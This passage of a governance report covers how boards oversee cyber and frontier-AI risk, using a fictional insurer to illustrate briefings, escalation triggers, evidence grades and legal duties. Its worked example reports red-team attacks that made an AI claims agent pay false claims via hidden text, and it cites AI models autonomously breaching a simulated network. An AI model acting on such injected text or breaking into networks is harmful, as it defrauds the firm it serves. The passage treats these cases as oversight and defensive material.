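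The closest thing to a template is an appendix to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), which pairs questions for boards with the evidence that would answer them. The regulators wrote it after nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. One question is whether staff can find and fix critical flaws quickly enough, and the evidence includes tested backups and proof that staff fixed flaws within an acceptable time. The questions came from the participants and aren't rules, but a firm that APRA or ASIC supervises would be unwise to ignore them.

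| Item | Why directors need it | Support in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision sought | They can read the evidence with a choice in mind | APRA and ASIC: evidence that frontier AI has influenced risk appetite or investment |
| What changed in the threat | Old ratings may assume slower or less skilled attackers | UK government: risk work should account for recent and expected changes |
| What is exposed | They can see what an attacker might reach | Australian Signals Directorate: which parts of the business would be most exposed |
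| What was tested and held | They learn which defences have survived an attack | APRA and ASIC: tested recovery and fallback arrangements |
| What was breached | A proven weakness needs money, a date or an explicit acceptance | Australian Signals Directorate: known weaknesses that fast attacks make more dangerous |
| What was not tested | Without this, they may take silence for safety | APRA: gaps in the scope and coverage of testing |
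| Overdue fixes | A delay leaves the risk in place without anyone having accepted it | Australian Signals Directorate: repairs delayed because a weakness seemed minor |
| Risks accepted, and by whom | They can check that the person had the authority and that the acceptance ends | UK government: senior ownership of risks and a defined risk appetite |
| Next review | They know the date and which events would bring it forward | UK government: quarterly reports; APRA: defined triggers |

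Every item should appear every quarter, even if the entry is "none". Otherwise a manager with three overdue repairs could leave out that row, and the directors might not notice. If the board has no decision to make that quarter, the page should say it is for information. After four such quarters in a row, the directors should ask whether management is making decisions that belong to the board.

### Cadence and escalation triggers

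A serious finding that arrives at a random time between quarterly meetings waits an average of six and a half weeks for the next one. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for US directors, suggest that boards may want reports on AI projects monthly or even every two weeks. Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member surveyed 200 US directors in September and October 2025, and 53% said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings (Corporate Board Member, *What Directors Think 2026*, 2026).

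A full briefing every two weeks would probably be a mistake for the insurer, because most of the nine items change slowly and directors would stop reading. The insurer could send the full page quarterly and a short monthly note listing only the measures outside their tolerance. Anything that can't wait a month needs an escalation trigger.

APRA expects boards to oversee an AI strategy with "clearly defined triggers aligned to resilience objectives", so that people act in time when AI isn't working as expected. A usable trigger gives the condition, the person who acts and the person who has to hear about it. The insurer might agree on these:

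| Condition | Who acts | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers miss more than 5 of the 50 planted false claims | Head of claims stops the agent paying | Chair of the risk committee, within a day |
| Attackers have a working exploit for an internet-facing server, and staff can't patch it within 24 hours | Chief information security officer may take it offline | Chief executive within 4 hours, and the chair of the board if the service is down for over 24 |
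| A red team reaches the payments system or customer records | Chief information security officer starts the repair | Chief risk officer and chair of the risk committee, within 2 working days |

"Any significant incident" is a poor trigger, because the manager responsible for the failure would decide whether it was significant. A trigger can also be too sensitive. If each of the insurer's 18 breaches had been reported to the whole board, directors would have received a report every three weeks on average over a year and might have missed the one that mattered. Management can check a proposed trigger by counting how often it would have applied in the past year.

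Almost all directors in PwC's 2025 survey thought their boards could guide the company through a crisis, but PwC's earlier surveys had found that many companies had no formal escalation plan. Participants in the Australian roundtables thought that weak incident plans, triggers and delegation could be as disruptive as weak technical controls. They wanted boards to decide in advance on escalation and recovery priorities, risk appetite, reliance on suppliers, communication and spending on resilience. According to the regulators' paper, any key decision that people would first debate during an incident is a priority gap.

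Suppose an intruder is inside the insurer's claims website on a Saturday night. The chief information security officer wants to shut the site down but doesn't know whether she has the authority, how long it can stay down, or what to tell customers. The board could have settled this in an hour in March by authorising her to close the site for up to 24 hours without asking anyone and naming a deputy in case she can't be reached. A written rule may still fail if the deputy has never seen it. Under the UK Code, boards should gain assurance that the organisation rehearses its incident plan at least once a year.

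### The insurer's page, twice

The insurer's board meets on 15 April 2027. Its management could send the following chart (all of the figures on both pages are invented).

| Area | Rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat | Amber | Rising, in line with the industry |
| Testing of AI systems | Green | 90 attack combinations tested |
| Claims-payment agent | Amber | Weakness found, controls in place |
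| Recovery | Amber | Plan rehearsed, improvements under way |
| AI vendor | Green | Vendor confirms its model is secure |
| **Overall** | **Amber** | **Stable** |

The directors can do little with this page except note it or ask for a better one, even though a manager could defend every line. The red team did test 90 combinations, and handlers do approve the agent's payments. But the page doesn't show how much money is at risk or which controls nobody has tried to get past, and it gives the directors no decision to make.

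The full version also fits on one page.

| Item | 15 April 2027 |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | May the claims agent keep paying claims while 12 of 15 relevant attack types remain untested? The worst plausible loss is £500,000, and the board's limit for a single fraud is £250,000. |
| Options | (1) Continue, with handlers approving every payment, until testing ends on 30 September: no extra cost. (2) The same, but hire a second tester and finish by 31 May: £10,000. (3) Pay claims by hand until 30 September: £33,000. Management recommends option 2. |
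| What changed in the threat | In December, UK testers saw two AI models break into a hardened simulated network without human help. Free models may be as capable by June. |
| What is exposed | The agent pays 8,000 claims a year. Forty servers face the internet, and two suppliers can log in remotely. |
| Tested and held | 72 of 180 combinations of AI system and attack type, including 2 of 15 on the agent. |
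| Breached | 18 of 180. The agent paid a false £900 claim, and did so again in 7 of 20 repeat attempts. In October a red team reached the payments system in six days, and staff noticed on the ninth. |
| Not tested | 90 of 180. Nobody has yet checked whether handlers spot false claims (test due by 30 April). |
| Overdue fixes | Restoring the claims service takes 52 hours and the limit is 24. The repair was due on 28 February and is now due on 31 May. Owner: head of infrastructure. |
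| Risks accepted | Flooding of the agent with large documents, until 30 September, by the chief operating officer. |
| Next review | July board meeting, or sooner if handlers miss more than 5 of 50 planted claims or a test deadline passes. |

The third option costs £33,000 because paying by hand for five and a half months costs £55,000 but saves £22,000 in approvals. With this page, the directors can reject all three options and choose a better one, in which the insurer pays by hand only until a second tester finishes on 31 May. That costs £19,000, with £9,000 for the six weeks and £10,000 for the tester, and the agent makes no payments while its defences are unknown. If the tests find a weakness, the agent stays off for longer, at a net cost of about £6,000 a month.

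The directors could also reasonably choose the first option, and the minutes would then show that they knowingly accepted a possible loss of twice their own limit. A director might ask the finance team whether a fraud of £500,000 could really go unnoticed.

### Evidence grades and the rule against softening

The quality of the page depends on what management allows onto it. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight. To prevent this, *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes that an independent team test the assumptions that must be true for the strategy behind an AI purchase to make sense, such as the expected savings or the company's ability to leave its vendor, and grade the evidence for each. The proposal does not cover the security of individual systems.

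The grades transfer easily to a security briefing. The examples in the table apply them to the insurer.

| Grade | Janssen's meaning | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current, traceable evidence supports it | The agent pays 8,000 claims a year |
| Tested | A test, pilot, audit or independent review supports it | Two types of attack failed against the agent |
| Inferred | It rests on similar cases or expert judgement | The fraud has a 10% to 30% chance of happening in a year |
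| Asserted | Somebody has stated it without enough evidence | Handlers will catch the false claims |
| Contradicted | There is evidence against it | Staff can restore the claims service within 24 hours |
| Unknown | The evidence is unavailable, inaccessible or withheld | How the vendor tested its latest model |

In Janssen's scheme, the board shouldn't base a decision on anything graded "asserted", should treat "unknown" as a finding in its own right, and must redesign, reject or explicitly accept anything graded "contradicted". The amber chart's claim of "controls in place" depends on the handlers, so it would be graded "asserted" and would no longer count as reassurance.

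Janssen also wants the audit committee, or a similar independent committee, to commission the team and record the scope in the minutes. The owner of the strategy can't narrow the scope. The team reports any refusal to give it access to a document. Management can correct factual errors but "may not delete, soften, or rewrite findings", and it submits its response to the committee as a separate document.

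The difference between correcting a finding and softening it isn't always obvious. If the testers wrote that the agent paid £9,000 and the bank statement shows £900, changing the number is a correction. If they wrote "a stranger can make the agent pay false claims", a manager who changes it to "there is an opportunity to strengthen payment controls" softens the finding. A manager may also have relevant context, such as that the finance team checks payments weekly. That belongs in the response, where directors can ask whether anyone has tested the check.

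After the meeting, the board records what it reviewed, the grades, the unresolved exposures, management's response, its decision and what would make it reconsider. The board can approve, approve with conditions, defer, order a redesign or reject. The insurer's record might read: "The agent will stop paying claims until the 12 tests are complete. The board will reconsider on 1 June, or if paying a claim by hand takes longer than five days."

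Nobody has tested the proposal. Janssen calls it a design that still needs validation, and suggests four checks:

- applying it to past AI projects that failed, to see whether it would have exposed the weak assumptions
- running simulated board decisions with and without it
- measuring whether independent reviewers give the same grades
- trying it on a live decision

In security testing, two failed attacks and 3,000 failed attacks would both be graded "tested", so the insurer should print the number of attempts beside the grade. Janssen also bars the team from advising on implementation. That makes sense for a strategy review, but a technical red team shouldn't follow it too strictly, since the bank schemes depend on testers and defenders working through the attack together afterwards.

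The rule against softening is probably the most valuable part, and it takes almost no effort. A board could adopt it at its next meeting by asking for the testers' own unedited summary behind management's page. Testers have biases too, and a firm that hopes to sell more work may exaggerate a finding. Confirmation from a second tester and a separate response from management help guard against this.

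### Colours, ranges and scenarios

Charts like the amber one usually come from a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence with a colour in each square. The risk analyst Tony Cox published a well-known critique of these grids in 2008. According to a summary by Julian Talbot (2018), who defends them, Cox argued that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. He also argued that it can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

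For example, suppose that in the insurer's matrix a yearly chance of 10% to 30% is "medium", a chance above 30% is "high", and a loss between £100,000 and £1 million is "medium". A medium loss is then rated amber if its chance is medium and red if its chance is high.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Colour | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | £110,000 | Red | £34,100 |
| B | 29% | £950,000 | Amber | £275,500 |
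| C | 11% | £110,000 | Amber | £12,100 |

Risk B is eight times as large as A but has a milder colour. C has the same colour as B, though B is 23 times as large. A board that funded the red risks first would spend its money in the wrong place. Cox found that where frequent events tend to be small and rare ones large, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is worrying for boards because much cyber risk follows that pattern, with many small frauds and an occasional disaster.

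Talbot concedes that a matrix can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it, but argues that it presents complex data concisely and gets quick results from a workshop. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends abandoning matrices for fully quantitative methods. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the charts are easy to understand. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, matrices weren't always better than plain text. People understood them better when the labels showed that each step on the scale was a multiple of the one before. So the main argument for the colour chart, that directors grasp it quickly, holds only some of the time and depends on the design.

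The insurer's expected loss from the fraud rests on judgement, so reporting only the midpoint, £100,000 a year, would make it look more certain than it is. Giving the range of £50,000 to £150,000 is more honest, but directors may still find it hard to picture, and neither figure shows that a single fraud could cost £500,000. A short scenario in which a gang files 500 false claims over 16 working days and nobody notices would make that clearer. Scenarios can also mislead, because a vivid story about a rare event may lead directors to spend money on it that would be better spent on a dull, frequent loss.

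None of these methods can put a likelihood on untested attacks, and a matrix has no way to show that a likelihood is unknown. The insurer's best option seems to be to report a money range where there is evidence, one scenario for the worst plausible loss, and a count of what nobody has tested. It can keep the colours if they show only whether a measure is within the tolerance the board agreed. Red would then mean that the measure is past the limit, and directors would not have to guess what amber means.

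### Detail and comprehension

Directors already complain about their board papers. Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026) describes a Board Intelligence survey of directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in several countries. In it, 86% of directors said overly rigid or inconsistent processes had led to delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the past six months, and 41% said their boards spent at least half of their meeting time on past performance. Board Intelligence blames some of this on badly structured materials full of unnecessary detail. Corporate Board Member found that 58% of directors want fewer presentations and more time for strategic planning.

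Brief wording, such as "Amber, stable", can still be unclear. When the UK government had a draft of its Code tested, directors liked the plain, brief wording, but many couldn't tell what some of the actions required. One spent about an hour trying to work out the intention of a single section.

Before the meeting, the company secretary could give the page to one director and take it back after five minutes. The director should then be able to state the decision, the largest plausible loss and the most important thing nobody has tested. If not, the page needs rewriting, whatever its length. Supporting evidence, such as the testers' summary and the full list of overdue repairs, can go in an annex for directors who want to challenge something. Management will always have to leave things out, so the board should require in advance that any measure outside its tolerance goes on the page.

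### Candour, leaks and lawsuits

A thief who obtained the insurer's page would learn that the claims agent has paid false claims and that testers haven't tried most of the attacks on it. Management can reduce that danger without misleading the directors. The page doesn't mention hidden text, the server the red team entered through or the suppliers' logins, and those details can stay with the security team. Directors can read the page in a system that an intruder on the company's network couldn't reach. They still need the counts, the money and the dates, which are much less useful to an attacker than the method.

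Lawsuits are harder to plan for. If a gang does steal £500,000, customers or shareholders may try to use the page to show that the directors knew about the weakness. Even so, an accurate page with a reasoned decision would look better beside the testers' report, which would exist either way, than the reassuring amber chart a nervous lawyer might advise. If the lawyer advised an oral briefing instead, a director who joined the board in June wouldn't know what the others had accepted in April.

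Overstatement carries legal risk as well. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes US securities class actions that accuse companies and their directors of "AI-washing", or misleading investors by exaggerating the role and performance of their AI. An accurate internal page helps keep public statements accurate, but it would also be damaging evidence against a company whose public statements were rosier. On balance, the case for writing things down is stronger, at least for a board that intends to act on what it reads. The page should contain facts, decisions and reasons, and leave out speculation about who was careless. Lawyers can check it for accuracy, but they shouldn't soften it either.

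### What boards do now

Boards have become more interested in AI. NACD surveyed 132 directors of US public companies between 16 and 30 June 2026, and 65% put AI among the top five issues on their agendas, up from 27% in early 2025, according to Associations Now. Deloitte's *Board governance in 2026* reports that US directors and executives (141 respondents) are paying more attention to technology and cyber security. Their practices have changed more slowly. In NACD's 2025 survey of 211 directors, more than 62% set aside meeting time for AI, but only 21% had checked where their companies used it. Any coverage figure is unreliable without that check.

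The advisory firm BDO surveyed more than 200 US directors in June 2026 and published the results on 19 October. Geller (2026) reports in *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* that 80% said their board had a clear framework for overseeing AI adoption and cyber risk. But according to the headline of Compliance Week's *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (2026), keeping pace with AI is a top challenge.

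Directors are less confident when the questions are more specific. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies found that 71% thought their boards needed stronger AI skills. According to OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish news report on the same survey, 82% said the metrics they get on how AI's results and risks affect business performance are fair or poor, or that they get none. Only 44% said their boards had clarified the escalation rules for serious cyber incidents in the past year, though some of the other boards may already have had clear rules. A board can have a framework, as most of BDO's respondents say, and still get little useful information through it.

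Executives rate boards lower than directors do. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41% of executives rated their boards as good or excellent, a record, up from 29% in 2021. In BCG's *Sixty-One Percent of CEOs Say Their Boards Are Rushing AI Transformation* (2026), three-quarters of the 274 directors thought their knowledge of AI at least matched that of their peers, while nearly 40% of the 351 chief executives said boards lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy. Chief executives aren't neutral judges of the people who can dismiss them, but their answers are a reason not to take the directors' ratings of themselves at face value.

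Some of the most quotable figures come from tiny samples. *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026), from the research firm IANS, reports that only 29% of directors call the cyber updates they receive very effective. IANS also found that 53% wanted better reporting on the impact of evolving threats. Both findings support fuller briefings, but IANS surveyed 17 directors, so the 29% is five people. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%. IANS's figures on how often security chiefs report to boards are more reliable because it surveyed 663 of them.

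None of these surveys measured whether boards with better briefings make better decisions. The closest is Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), for which the consulting firm surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025. Among organisations that reported high returns on AI, 63% discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. Frequent discussion may improve returns, but boards may also discuss AI more when it is going well or when the company has spent more on it. Respondents also judged their own organisations' returns, and returns are a poor measure of security.

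The UK government's pilot of the draft Code is the nearest thing to a trial of guidance like this. Arculus Cyber Security's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice Pilot* reports that 27 organisations joined, 19 assessed themselves and 12 gave interviews. They had five weeks, ending on 15 March 2024, and implemented very little, either because they thought they were already doing most of it or because they had too little time. Participants commonly estimated that the whole Code would take six months to a year to introduce. They rated themselves 2.16 on average for quarterly reporting with agreed target ranges, on a scale from 0 to 5 where 2 means "done but not embedded". They were volunteers, and 18 of the 19 that assessed themselves already met a security standard, so a typical company might well score lower.

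Some directors also passed the questionnaires to their IT or security staff, and the researchers had to step in to get the directors' own answers. A board could similarly leave the judgment to staff by approving whatever management recommends in a one-page briefing. The insurer can check for this by listing the decisions that directors changed, delayed or made more expensive after reading its last four briefings. An empty list might mean that management's recommendations were excellent, but the chair should investigate before assuming so.

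## Who answers for a gap left open

Suppose the insurer's directors had let the claims agent keep paying claims, and in July a gang had used one of the untested attacks to steal £300,000. The head of engineering would point out that nobody had reported a flaw to repair. The head of claims had run the agent as the board approved. The chief information security officer (CISO) had asked for £24,000 for testing and received half. Listing all three as "accountable" for the agent on an organisation chart would not settle who answers for the theft, because the word has four different meanings.

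### Four meanings of "accountable"

| Meaning | Question it answers | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the fix | Who has to make the change by the deadline? | Head of engineering |
| Owning the system | Who decides what it is for, pays for it and can switch it off? | Head of claims |
| Accepting the risk | Who may decide to live with it? | The board, because a £500,000 loss is above its £250,000 limit |
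| Answering afterwards | Who has to explain the outcome, and to whom? | The chief executive to the board, the board to shareholders, and the company and some named executives to regulators |

In a small firm, the founder may fill every row. In a large one, problems arise when someone has to answer for a decision they had no power to make. CISOs are especially prone to this because people blame them for a breach even if another department controlled the budget and the power to shut the system down. The person who made a decision may also avoid answering for it. For example, a product manager may accept a risk and then change jobs, leaving a successor to explain the loss months later.

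A board can hand the first three jobs to other people, but it can't hand over the last one completely. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) says in its guidance that the board delegates responsibility and resources to management but remains "ultimately accountable for governance". If the insurer's directors let managers accept small risks, the directors still answer for the limits they set and for checking that managers kept to them.

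A finding usually has an obvious person to fix it, but nobody is responsible for a gap until someone assigns it, as the insurer did when it gave the 12 untested attacks to the CISO with a deadline. Nobody can assign the testing of an agent that is missing from the inventory, but the directors and executives would still have to explain why the company didn't know about it.

### The three lines model

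Many large companies use the three lines model to divide the work of managing risk. The IIA publishes the best-known version. The first line is the operating teams, who run the products and manage their risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who support and challenge the operating teams. The third line is internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board. The board hires and dismisses the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the auditors without managers present.

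At the insurer, the head of claims is in the first line and the chief risk officer (CRO) is in the second. The CISO is partly in both, because she runs the defences and also sets security rules for other departments. The IIA allows companies to blend the first and second lines but keeps internal audit separate. In its view, risk specialists are never fully independent of management, even if they report directly to the board, because they take part in management's decisions. Internal auditors stay independent by making no such decisions and by declining to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for.

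In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes the model for AI companies. He gives research and product managers everyday responsibility for risk, and advises against splitting the top job between several executives because that dilutes responsibility. Big technology companies already had risk teams and internal auditors, but these mostly watched business risks such as lawsuits, so he suggests they also cover harm to society. Smaller laboratories would have to create the audit role or give it to at least one person.

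Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, says internal auditors could ask which dangerous abilities a developer had failed to test for, sit in when staff interpret worrying results, and take reports from employees who are afraid to speak up. He judged from public information that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function at the time. He also cautions that audits add friction, that senior managers can find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

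The evidence that the model reduces risk is weak. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisations followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it works. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at German multinationals found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics say the model gives false comfort because nobody is really in charge when several people share responsibility. Schuett replies that the results probably depend on how a company implements the model. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on poor implementation.

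The red team's place in the model depends on who hires it. If the head of claims hires testers before launching the agent, the testers are helping an operating team. If the CRO hires them to check the head of claims' assurances, the testers belong to the risk function. Internal audit could also hire them, and Schuett suggests doing so to find out whether everyone else has identified the relevant risks. The testers might use the same hidden text each time, but in each case a different person would choose the targets, read the results first and be able to stop the test.

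### Should the red team report to the board?

CISOs usually commission the red team, so they are the first to see findings that embarrass them. The main argument for giving the red team a direct line to a board committee is that its findings would no longer have to pass through the CISO. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, which Schuett describes as an information gap between those who must oversee risk and those who manage it. A direct line would also protect the testers' scope and budget, because a CISO who expects bad news about the payments system couldn't quietly send the team to test a less important one.

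There are good arguments against it too. Testers need engineers to explain how systems work and help replay attacks, and engineers may stop cooperating if any conversation could be reported to directors. The committee would receive technical material that it can't judge, and might begin to direct repairs itself. Managers could also treat findings as the committee's business and wait for instructions, which would make it less clear than before who owns the repair.

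A direct reporting line doesn't guarantee independence either. By the IIA's reasoning, testers who help design a repair can't give an independent opinion on it.

Heads of internal audit may report to an executive for administrative purposes but answer mainly to the board, and a similar arrangement could work as a compromise for the insurer's red team. The team could work for the CISO from day to day, while the risk committee approves its yearly scope and budget, has to agree before anyone dismisses its leader, and meets that person alone twice a year. The committee would also receive the testers' own summary unedited. This seems better for the insurer than moving the team fully under the board, because it keeps the testers close to the engineers and removes the CISO's power to suppress a result. It would do less for a company whose chief executive wants a result suppressed, since the CISO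 works for the chief executive. Such a company has a stronger case for putting the team under internal audit or having the committee hire outside testers.

### A rule for accepting risk

Someone has to be able to accept a known gap, or every minor finding would stop work. There is no standard rule for who can do this, but a workable one has four parts: a limit by size, an expiry date, a named person, and a ban on acceptance by anyone whose budget benefits. The insurer's version might look like this (the figures are invented).

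| Worst plausible loss | Who may accept it | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £25,000 | A head of department | 12 months |
| £25,000 to £100,000 | An executive | 6 months |
| £100,000 to £250,000 | The chief executive, with the CRO's written opinion | 6 months |
| Over £250,000 | The board | 3 months |

The limits use the worst plausible loss because a disastrous loss can have a low expected value. At the low end of the insurer's estimate, the claims fraud has an expected loss of only £50,000 a year, which a single executive could accept if the table used expected losses. The table also works for untested gaps. Risks with the same cause should count together, as in the company's register. Otherwise, ten heads of department could each accept £24,000 of exposure to hidden text without the chief executive hearing about the total.

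An expiry date on an accepted risk has little effect if it is easy to extend. When the term ends, the company should by default restrict the system until somebody signs again, and each renewal should go one level up. A risk that a head of department accepted in January 2027 would then go to an executive in January 2028 and to the chief executive in July 2028. A named person has to sign, because "the claims department accepts" doesn't identify anyone who can be asked about the decision. If the signer leaves, the successor should have 30 days to sign or restrict the system.

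The ban on beneficiaries signing the acceptance addresses a mismatch of incentives. The head of claims would save £48,000 a year by ending the human approvals, while the loss from a fraud would fall on the whole company. She should still be involved, because she knows more about the agent than anyone else. She can write the case for acceptance and somebody else can sign it.

By this rule, one signature in the insurer's plan is doubtful. The chief operating officer accepted the risk that large documents would flood the agent, but if the claims budget is part of his, he benefits from not paying for protection. The CRO isn't a good substitute, because she would then have to challenge her own decision. The finance director could sign. The ban stops working at the top of the company, because almost any saving may help the chief executive's bonus. This is another reason for non-executive directors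 to sign the largest acceptances.

A limit in pounds also doesn't account for harm to other people. A leak of medical records might cost the insurer £80,000 and do its customers far more harm. The insurer can choose to risk its own money, but its customers haven't agreed to the risk, and signing off on an illegal practice doesn't make it legal. Any risk of serious harm to customers should therefore go to the board, whatever it would cost the company, and a known breach of the law should go to the people who can end it.

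### What the law requires, and of whom

Some laws on this subject put a duty on the board as a body, some put one on named executives, and one mainly requires the company to describe what it does.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Consequences for individuals | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 5 | Boards of EU financial firms | Approve, oversee and be responsible for managing technology risk | Penalties, under conditions set by national law | Has applied since January 2025 |
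| NIS2, Article 20 | EU states, which must pass laws binding boards in critical sectors | Boards approve and oversee security measures and take training | Liability under national law | Some states are late |
| Item 106 | Companies that file US annual reports | Describe how the company manages and oversees cyber risk | None for weak security as such | In force, under review |
| Senior Managers Regime | Named senior managers at UK financial firms | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Fines and bans | In force |
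| Financial Accountability Regime | Named executives and directors at Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees | Act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches | Disqualification, loss of deferred bonuses | In force |

DORA is the most explicit about who answers for a gap. Under the text in Advisera's *Article 5*, the board must "bear the ultimate responsibility" for the firm's technology risk, even if managers do the work. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Management Body Requirements*, counts nine duties that the board can't delegate. One is to allocate the budget for resilience, so directors who approve a repair plan without funding it are themselves at fault.

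NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, while EU financial firms follow DORA's rules on technology risk. NIS2 is a directive, so it works through national laws. States must ensure that boards approve and oversee security measures and "can be held liable for infringements" (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that directors must also know enough to identify and assess cyber risks. The extent of a director's personal liability varies by country. By July 2026, Ireland had published guidance for boards, but its law implementing NIS2 was still a bill, according to Inside Privacy's *Irish NCSC Issues Cyber Governance Guidance for Management Boards*.

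Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rules on what companies must tell investors, requires a company to describe its processes for managing serious cyber risks, the board's oversight and management's role. The company doesn't have to run a red team or meet a standard of security, but it can get into trouble for a misleading description. The legal blog freewritings.law reports that on 10 April 2026 five banking trade groups asked the SEC to repeal the item or narrow it sharply, arguing that it gives one risk outsized weight. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, with final rules on some proposals due in early 2027. The SEC's November proposal on executive pay leaves Item 106 alone, but the item may still be changed or repealed in the review.

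The UK regime would apply to the fictional insurer. Regulators approve the holders of certain senior posts, and each holder has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the responsible manager, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that post could reasonably have taken. The best-known technology case followed a failed computer migration at the bank TSB in 2018. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators consulted on lightening the regime, mainly by cutting approvals and paperwork.

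Australia's regime is similar. It has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Firms must also hold back part of senior people's larger bonuses for several years. *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Corrs, lists the regime among the duties that continue to apply as firms adopt AI.

### The FIIG judgment

In Australia's most relevant court case, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), the regulator ASIC sued a bond broker for breaching the general duties of a licensed financial firm. The Financial Accountability Regime didn't apply because FIIG isn't a bank, insurer or pension trustee, and its failures ended before the regime began. According to ASIC (2026), attackers downloaded about 385 gigabytes of data from FIIG's servers in May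 2023, and the firm told some 18,000 clients that their information might be at risk.

FIIG had made its chief operating officer responsible for IT security. Its 9 to 14 IT staff lacked the security skills and the time for the job. In more than four years, it paid for one round of external penetration testing, in February 2023, and one vulnerability test of its website. FIIG admitted that its measures were inadequate, and the agreed shortcomings included the failure to run a penetration test every year and after significant changes. A coverage gap can therefore form part of a legal breach, at least for a firm that controlled about A$3 billion of clients' assets. The precedent is weaker because the parties agreed on the facts and the penalty, so nobody argued the other side. The judge also stressed that a successful attack doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

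The court ordered FIIG to pay A$2.5 million plus A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs, and it penalised no individual. The judge noted that adequate security would have cost about A$1.2 million over the period, so the penalty was meant to make neglect more expensive than compliance. That works only if firms expect to be caught. With FIIG's own clean-up bill of about A$1.5 million, neglect cost it A$4.5 million. A firm that cared only about money would still have expected to save by doing nothing if it put the chance of these losses below about 27% (1.2 ÷ 4.5). The order also requires one person to vouch for the repairs. An independent expert will review FIIG's security, and the chief executive must then attest, after reasonable enquiries, that the firm has made the repairs.

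### Why shareholders usually lose in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have shaped the law on directors who fail to oversee risk. The starting point is the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information, but that a claim that they had failed to do so was perhaps the hardest kind for a shareholder to win.

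*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) describes the two grounds for director liability that Delaware's Supreme Court defined in 2006. Either the directors "utterly failed" to put any reporting system in place, or they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Both failures count as bad faith.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after its ice cream infected customers with listeria and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee for food safety, no rule that such reports should reach it, and no minutes showing that it regularly discussed the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

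Shareholders have had less success suing over cyber attacks. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, a shareholder sued Marriott's directors after hackers stole guests' data from a hotel chain Marriott had bought. The judge wrote in 2021 that "corporate governance must evolve" to address cyber risk, but dismissed the case. The directors had received regular reports on cyber risk and hired outside consultants, and managers had told them the company was dealing with the weaknesses.

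Russian hackers used a product made by the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers, and its directors were sued. According to the complaint, the full board didn't discuss cyber security in the 26 months before the attack became public, and one committee received a single briefing. The court dismissed the suit in September 2022, even though cyber security was "mission critical" for an online software provider (*Chancery Court explains dismissal, short life of SolarWinds suit*, 2022). It reasoned that poor reporting between a committee and the board wasn't the same as having no system. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023).

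Four obstacles explain these results.

- The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to go ahead has to show that at least half the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, for example because they face a real threat of liability. On a board of nine, that means five people.
- The shareholder must plead specific facts before getting access to most of the company's documents.
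- Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do. The shareholder therefore has to show bad faith, and a board that tried badly usually hasn't acted in bad faith.
- The *Caremark* claims that survived generally involved companies that broke the law, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes. A hacked company is usually the victim of a crime.

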